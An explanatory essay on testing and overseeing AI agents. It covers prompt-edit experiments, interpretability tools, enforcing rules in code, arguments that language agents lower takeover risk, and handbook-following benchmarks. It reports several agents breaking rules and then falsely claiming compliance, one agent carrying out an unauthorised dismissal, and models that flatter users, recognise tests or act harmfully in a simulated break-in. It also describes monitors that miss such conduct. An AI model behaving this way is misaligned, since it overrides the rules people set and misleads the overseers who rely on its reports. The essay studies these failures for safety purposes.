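Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can test an edit instead of predicting its effect. Their AI investigator typically tried 10 to 15 edits for each behaviour, with 30 replies per version, for about $1.90 in fees plus the cost of running the model under study. Thirty replies are enough to detect only very large changes, but for those, the experiment is cheap enough to run instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion.

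Models may be more useful for deciding what to test. In a side experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 read descriptions of four strange behaviours whose causes other researchers had found. Each model named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A model could similarly read a diff and suggest ten ways the agent might go wrong, though the team would still need to run those situations to find out whether it does.

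### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. White-box methods inspect these numbers and might show how a line in the prompt leads to an action.

Some of these methods trace the steps a model takes to reach a particular answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a well-known case in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal component associated with Texas, and when they replaced it with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the component influenced the answer. But the analysis took a lot of human work for one prompt, and a reviewer needs to know how often a behaviour occurs across thousands of requests.

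Other methods translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

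Šekrst and Geld object that successfully rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does. False statements are also common in these descriptions in practice. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that limits the growth of false statements.

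To help review an edit, descriptions of a model's activations would need to show whether a piece of text caused an action. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from the description whether the mark had misled it or it would have made the same error anyway. Their improvements to the method raised most of its other scores but not this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. The method also takes too much compute to apply to every token of a long transcript.

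Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar result. None of three white-box tools improved Opus 4.8's predictions of the effects of edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of them. The descriptions that Opus consulted stated the cause outright for three of the 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. In the Twitch case, the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Opus concluded that the other tool's default value didn't matter. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

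These experiments used fairly small models. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and they may also be the best option for questions that editing a prompt can't settle, such as whether a model internally represented a situation as a possible test without saying so in its output.

The largest interpretability teams have adjusted their aims accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more immediate problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announces a similar shift at Anthropic. The team now concentrates on work that could affect safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misconduct that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.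 Lindsey considers tools that turn activations into text promising, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A team could use them to investigate a failure that an experiment has revealed, but they can't yet replace the experiment.

### Moving a rule into code

Some rules don't need a behavioural test because code can enforce them. Take an agent whose tool for deleting files has the docstring "Never delete without confirmation." Even 300 clean test runs would leave room for a failure rate of 1%. The harness can ask the user itself:

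```python
def run_tool(call, user):
    if call.name == "delete_file":
        path = resolve(call.arguments["path"])
        if not user.confirm(f"Delete {path}?"):
            return "The user declined. The file is still there."
        return delete_exactly(path)
    return TOOLS[call.name](**call.arguments)
```

Here `user.confirm` opens a dialog outside the conversation, so the model can't answer it. Adding a `confirmed` parameter to the tool's schema would be weaker, because the model fills in the parameters and could write `true` without having asked anyone. The code also works out the exact path before opening the dialog, so the user approves the same file that the tool deletes.

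A static analyser can now check that `delete_file` never runs without the dialog, whatever the prompt contains. One unit test covers the case where the user declines. The MAX tool, which was described as showing a confirmation prompt but submitted orders without one, would have failed such a test.

The rule holds only for this route, though. An agent that can use the command line can delete the file with `rm` or overwrite it with an empty one. To prevent this, the team would have to run the agent under an account that can't delete or overwrite protected files, and let only the code behind the dialog do so. The docstring was presumably meant to make the user consider the decision, but the code guarantees only a click. A user who sees forty dialogs a day may stop reading them, so keeping old versions of files would help as well.

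The description should still state that the harness will ask the user for confirmation. Otherwise, the agent may ask the same question in the conversation first. If the model ignores this statement, the user may have to answer twice, but no file will be deleted without confirmation.

Other rules can move only in part:

| Rule in prose | What code can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
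| Spend at most $50 | A limit in the payment service | Whether a purchase is worthwhile |
| Email only colleagues | A list of permitted domains | Which colleague should get the message |
| Don't refactor unrelated code | A list of files the agent may change | What counts as unrelated within them |
| Ask if the company is ambiguous | A name lookup that stops when it finds several matches | Whether the agent passes on the user's own words |
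| Be brief unless the task needs detail | A maximum length | When detail is necessary |

The row about ambiguous companies shows that a tool's design can replace some of the instructions in its description. The stock tool accepts a ticker symbol, so the model has to choose a company before any code runs. If the tool accepted a name instead, it could look up "Delta", find two companies and return a request to ask the user which one they meant. The model could still choose for the user by passing "Delta Air Lines", but the code would catch the simple cases.

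A rule is hard to replace with a fixed condition when applying it requires understanding the situation. No fixed condition can determine when a task needs detail, whether a reply is misleading, or which of two suitable tools is better. A team can have a second model judge such cases while the agent runs. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three break-ins it examined closely. Another of its monitors, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the network as simulated. The second model also follows a prompt, so it needs the same tests as the agent.

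### Cost, real use and recognised tests

The obvious objection to all this is the cost. The instructions or tool definitions changed roughly 550 times across the 1,886 releases that Paixão and colleagues studied. Testing each change on 870 paired tasks with one model would have cost between $0.3 million and $2.5 million in total for the five agents. Companies with millions of users can afford that, and mistakes cost them money too. Anthropic, for example, reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers after the problems in April. But a volunteer who maintains an MCP server can't spend thousands of dollars testing a change to one sentence.

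The effort can depend on what the agent can do. Writing down the intended effect and comparing rendered contexts take minutes, and sixty runs can reveal a disaster for less than $200. It makes sense to reserve the large comparisons for agents with many users, and for edits to text that governs how an agent handles money, private data or deletion. Moving the most dangerous rules into code reduces the cost further, because the team no longer has to measure very small failure rates for them.

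Tests also miss much of what happens in real use. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the problems that Claude Code's users reported. Before the 2026 break-ins, the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. These gaps are a reason to release changes in stages and search logs, and they mean that passing a test is evidence only about situations like the ones in the test.

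A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If recognition affects two versions equally, comparing them may still reveal the difference between them. But if the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, both versions score zero failures and the comparison can't show how they differ in use. An edit can also make a test easier to recognise, for example by adding an artificial-looking name.

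Teams can build test tasks from real sessions, with real documents and ordinary mistakes left in, so that the model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic still calls building evaluations that represent a model's behaviour in deployment an open research problem. When it tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in its replica of the break-in, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The researchers are therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems. A deletion dialog in the harness, by contrast, works the same way whether or not the model believes the files are real.

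## Whether readable instructions make agents easier to oversee

A confirmation dialog is more dependable than a docstring, but code can't replace every rule. People can read the rules that stay in prose, unlike whatever a model learned in training. Some philosophers conclude from this that an agent steered by text is safer to build than one whose aims exist only in its weights.

The fullest statement of this view is Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are each run by a language model and a file of sentences. The program adds a resident's observations to the file, has the model rate their importance, and asks it for a plan for the next day. One resident had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes. The argument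 has three premises:

1. The harness stores the agent's goals and plans as text.
2. People can read and edit that text.
3. The agent acts on the text's ordinary meaning.

If all three are true, people can oversee the agent by reading the text.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents that learn a goal from a numerical reward. Researchers tried to teach such a reward-trained agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent can receive the instruction in English, and its model already distinguishes stacking a brick from flipping it.

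They also show how far their argument might lower the risk that humanity permanently loses control of advanced AI. They start from estimates that Joseph Carlsmith made in 2021. Each probability assumes that such AI exists and that the steps above it have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
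| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The reductions are illustrative rather than measured. Readable plans matter most for disempowerment, because people could detect and disable an agent that had written down a dangerous plan. If reading the plans did not help at that step, the revised totals would be about 0.5% and 3.7%.

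### Habits that no file records

Training can leave a model with habits that its instructions omit or even forbid. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on GPT-4o that guided people through four days of reflection on their careers. They classified all 17,930 turns of its conversations with 185 participants and compared its behaviour with its system prompt. The agent followed easily checked rules, such as a limit on reply length. It was also supposed to challenge people gently and not flatter them, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them.

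The trial used two system prompts, and the agent failed to follow the rules about manner under both, which suggests that the cause was the model more than the wording. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better, but the case shows that an agent can stray far from a clear instruction without anyone noticing.

The designers had also guarded against flattery, but it had no measurable link to how participants fared. The participants whom the agent repeatedly pressed for a decision the most reported the most doubt about their careers at the end. That link is observational, so other differences between the participants could explain it.

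Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model's inner workings are hard to interpret, but reply that human neurons are too, and people still understand one another through beliefs, desires and plans. They also consider the worry that a future model might have its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. They think this would be very difficult because nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent. The model's weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store a long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

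The claim about what the model knows suited Smallville, where a single request might only ask how important a memory was, but not today's agents, whose rendered context includes tool definitions and often a description of the agent's job. The point about memory is stronger, but it doesn't cover every case. A model that works out the same plan afresh at each step doesn't need to store it, and a habit such as flattery involves no plan. *Position* (2025), a paper about treating such systems as normal agents, similarly argues that memory, tools and planning modules make an agent more robust without fully removing the underlying model's faults.

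Goldstein has since co-written work that is less hopeful about alignment in general. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list challenges to alignment, including that AIs will form goals that conflict with human goals.

### What reading can achieve

Agents can produce too much text for people to read all of it. In one benchmark of office work, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting generated close to 60,000 tokens per task, or roughly 45,000 words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a second, less capable model could check each plan for danger and stop the agent if the plan fails the check. This makes the reading manageable, but the second model can make the same mistake as the first, as Anthropic's monitor would have done in the Mythos 5 break-in.

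A reader also has to know what the harness does with the text, because ordinary code can shorten, reorder or omit parts of it before sending it to the model. In a contrived case, a harness could store the opposite of every task and reverse it before sending it, so that a stored "Do not email the client" meant that the agent should send the email. Someone who reads the harness's code can usually work out what text the model will receive.

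People and models can understand a sentence and still be unreliable at predicting its effect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest asking the model for the pros and cons of a plan, and they expect its answers to track how its plans would change in other circumstances. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that a bare model's answers reveal what an agent built on it will do. An agent receives different inputs from a bare model, produces different outputs and interacts with its surroundings. The paper describes its own evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

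### Prompts written by optimisers

People learn less from reading a prompt when a program chose the words. An optimiser tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score, so a line can end up in the prompt without anyone having had a reason for it.

Yang and colleagues used an optimiser of this kind, a search program, to shorten prompts for Llama 3.3. It dropped 57.9% of the requirements from developers' own prompts, and the score it was improving also counted requirements that the new prompt no longer mentioned.

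Every sentence left in such a prompt is plain English, but the prompt no longer lists everything the developers want. A reader can't tell whether the optimiser removed a requirement because the model meets it anyway, because it interfered with another requirement, or by chance. Another optimiser in the same study, from OpenAI, made the prompts for travel advice about four times as long. Its users would have had much more to read, with no gain in requirements met.

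Developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the full list of requirements in a separate file and testing against it, as Yang and colleagues recommend. The incentive to use optimisers may also weaken. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a model reorganised a long set of instructions, merged the redundant ones and added notes on which should take priority. This helped weak models a lot, but either made no difference to strong ones or made them worse. If that holds for other kinds of rewriting, teams that use the best models will have less incentive to replace text that a person wrote for a reason.

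### How faithfully agents follow long instructions

The easiest premise to test is that agents act on the ordinary meaning of their instructions. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored results from IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models write reports that must include given keywords. All 24 model configurations followed 92% to 100% of the instructions when given 10 keywords, but 7% to 69% when given 500. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models in the original IFScale study performed steadily up to a certain number of instructions and then declined more sharply.

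In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), all seven models also followed a rule less reliably the further down the list it appeared.

Few agents have 500 rules, and most real rules are harder to apply than a keyword rule. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes AgentIF, a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications. Even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions, and models did worst on complicated sets of conditions and on tool descriptions. In *OctoBench* (2026), which has 217 coding tasks, eight models were consistently better at solving the task than at following its instructions.

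The most realistic test is *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), from the company Surge AI. It gave agents 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. An agent might have to deal with the day's emails "according to the handbook". Scripts checked an average of 12.7 criteria per task, including whether the agent had done anything the handbook forbids. A run passed only if it met every criterion.

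When Surge AI released the benchmark in June 2026, no model passed more than 22% of its runs. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 36.2%. A newer leaderboard, on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3% and three other models above 40%. Agents are quickly getting better at following long documents, though some of the gain may come from training on the benchmark's tasks, which Surge AI published and designed to be usable for training as well as evaluation.

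A strict score makes compliance look worse than it is for any single rule. If an agent met each criterion independently 95% of the time, its chance of meeting all of them on an average task would be

$$0.95^{12.7} \approx 0.52$$

which is about the current best score. Real failures cluster, so this is only a rough guide. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion per run, the score of Opus 4.8 rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an important control, such as an approval or a hold.

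In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one run it searched for written authorisation from the two people, which shows that it had found and understood the rule, but it went ahead after finding none.

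In almost every failed run, the agent confidently reported that it had followed the handbook. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, sent a request to an insurer without opening the patient's lab report, which was one day too old. It then reported that it had acted "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Anyone who oversaw these agents by reading their summaries would have been badly misled.

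The fuller records were much more useful. In a finance task, Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Its reasoning then called the analyst the finance controller, and it cleared the expense. Panavas and colleagues found this error by comparing the reasoning with the staff profiles. Nepal and colleagues likewise needed only the prompt and the transcripts to discover that their agent had ignored its rules about manner.

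These benchmarks can't show whether agents are also getting better at following rules about manner, because scripts can't score a rule such as "be gently challenging". Progress in following handbooks may carry over to such rules, but the reflection agent obeyed its length limit while ignoring its rules about manner.

### What text offers even when agents follow it badly

Readable instructions still help with oversight in some ways, even if agents often depart from them. A team can compare two versions of a prompt line by line, find out who wrote each line and publish the whole text. It can also remove single lines to test their effect and undo a bad edit quickly, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its length limit for Claude Code after four days.

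Weights are much harder to handle this way. A round of training changes a huge number of values at once, and no single value has an author or a stated purpose. A company can go back to an earlier model, but it loses the training's other improvements. Removing one unwanted behavior usually takes more training, which can have side effects.

This defence requires only that the text has an effect and that someone measures it. Nobody has to predict the effect by reading the text, so the defence supports testing prompts more than reading them. It also doesn't help with habits that come from the model's weights and persist whatever the prompt contains.

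### Easier for everyone to steer

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) grants that text makes agents easier to align but objects that this would also help criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Anyone who can give a powerful agent a goal in plain English can give it a harmful one. Yum argues that this probably makes language agents more harmful than beneficial overall, though he calls this part of his case speculative.

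In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious risk and that there may be difficult trade-offs. But he argues that Yum should compare a world with language agents to one where AI research continues without them. Many of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, depend on technology that will probably arrive either way. The list also omits the catastrophe that language agents are supposed to make less likely, a powerful system escaping human control.

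Both philosophers assume that agents follow their written instructions. An agent that ignores half of its instructions is harder for its owner to control, but a criminal can't fully rely on it either. As agents follow instructions more faithfully, they should become easier for owners to control and more useful to criminals.

### What each side would have to show

People who expect readable instructions to make agents easier to oversee would need to show that reading them helps reviewers. One test would give two groups of reviewers the same records of agents' actions, and give only one group the agents' prompts and plans as well. If that group caught more misconduct without raising many more false alarms, the result would show that reading the text helps. The test should include some agents whose training conflicts with their instructions, because agents without that conflict would be easy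 to oversee anyway.

The claim is that agents with readable goals are safer than agents without them, so showing that agents break written rules is not enough to refute it. An agent trained to follow a company's policies without a handbook might break them just as often and leave investigators less to read. The sceptical case would be strong if serious misconduct regularly left no trace in an agent's instructions, plans or reasoning, and if the readable text made overseers overconfident. The false reports in the handbook tests are some evidence of the risk of overconfidence, although no one measured whether the reports would have fooled a manager.

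A direct comparison would need two agents with the same policy, one that reads it as text and one that learned it in training. None of the benchmarks above includes such a pair. The second agent would also be hard to build without any written instructions, since it would still need a written request and tool descriptions to do any work.
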